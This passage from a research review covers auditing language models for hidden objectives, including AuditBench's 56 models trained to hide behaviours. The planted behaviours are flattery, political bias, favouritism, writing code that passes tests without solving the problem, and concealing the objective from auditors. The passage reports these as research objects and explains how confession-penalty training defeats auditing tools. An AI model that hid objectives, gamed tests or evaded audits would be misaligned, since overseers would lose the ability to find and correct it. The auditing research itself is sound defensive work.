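The estimated weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. A linear surrogate can therefore recover a planted objective quite accurately in the best conditions, when the objective is linear and the researcher knows all the features. The correlations could fall short of 1 because the models learned the weights imperfectly or because five weights were estimated from only 50 choices. Running the same regression on choices made with the exact planted weights would show how much of the shortfall comes from estimation.

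Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, in separate conversations that did not show the models' earlier choices. These reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from the choices. Answers from the original models, which had not been trained on the shoppers' choices, correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guesses about the weights can't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half of the shoppers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

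The improvement extended to preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new characters, such as a Jean Valjean who chooses between cereals, the correlation between the regression and the self-report rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. These characters have no answer key, so the correlation measures agreement between two imperfect summaries that could share the same mistake.

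The agreement doesn't prove that the models inspect their own workings, and the researchers leave that question open. Training a model to choose by certain weights may also teach it to say it uses them. All of the weights belong to characters, so even recovering them perfectly would provide little evidence of what GPT-4o favours when it isn't playing one.

### An objective that the model conceals

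A model with a harmful objective might hide it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which proposes training models to report their hidden objectives, Marks and colleagues used a reward model with exploitable flaws to train a misaligned model. They also trained it to conceal its objective, then asked four teams that didn't know the objective to look for it.

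Three of the four teams found the planted objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. Fitting a utility function usually requires a researcher to decide in advance which features matter, but none of these methods does.

A linear surrogate of the model's answers would probably have missed what made the objective worrying. Suppose a grader overrates bullet points in essays and rhymes in letters, and the model uses both because they please the grader. A surrogate with a feature for each habit could give both a positive weight and fit very well, but it would not represent their shared cause. If the model learned that the grader had come to dislike rhymes, it would stop using them, while the surrogate would still predict them.

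### Fifty-six models with known secrets

A test with only one planted objective can't show which kinds of objective are hard to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising the work of Anthropic researchers but not that of others. The team used two methods to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the models not to confess to it, which gives four models per behaviour.

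An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its secret. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format.

Success depended heavily on the training method. It averaged 51.3% on the easiest models, which were trained on invented documents describing their behaviour and then on example answers without confessions. The hardest models were trained on conversations demonstrating the behaviour, followed by training that also penalised confessions. Average success on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion may have worked so well on the models trained on documents because those documents contained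 something close to the answer.

Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easiest models, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with penalties for confessing, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Steering towards honesty was harmful overall, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. With any planted objective, a tool may produce a plausible confession whether or not it is true, and researchers can tell only by checking it against a record of what was planted.

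The agent easily found behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation, such as flattery, without special tools, but behaviours that depend on a particular trigger were harder to find. With chat alone, it rarely found the bias towards Anthropic researchers, and none of the tools that use activations helped. Another tool made the target write the user's messages, and the target produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

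A linear surrogate would have trouble capturing this behaviour because the behaviour depends on a combination of features. Suppose praise raises an answer's score by 1 when the user works at Anthropic and has no effect otherwise. If one test user in 50 works there, the best weight for praise in a simple sum is only 0.02. Unless the surrogate had a separate term for praise given to Anthropic staff, a researcher would probably dismiss that weight as noise.

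The agent sometimes missed the hidden behaviour even when it had the right evidence. One model secretly wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. Sparse autoencoders picked up features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and did not find the behaviour. In another case, features about AI governance led the agent to discover that the model was secretly hostile to AI regulation. The agent's success on one version of that model rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

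Even the hardest of these models may be easier to audit than one whose objective arose by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a network's activations, whereas ordinary training might spread an objective more widely. Still, Langosco and colleagues found an unplanted habit of running right in CoinRun by moving the coin, a test that doesn't depend on how the network stores its objective. But they knew to separate running right from reaching the coin, and working out what to separate is often the hardest part of testing a language model.
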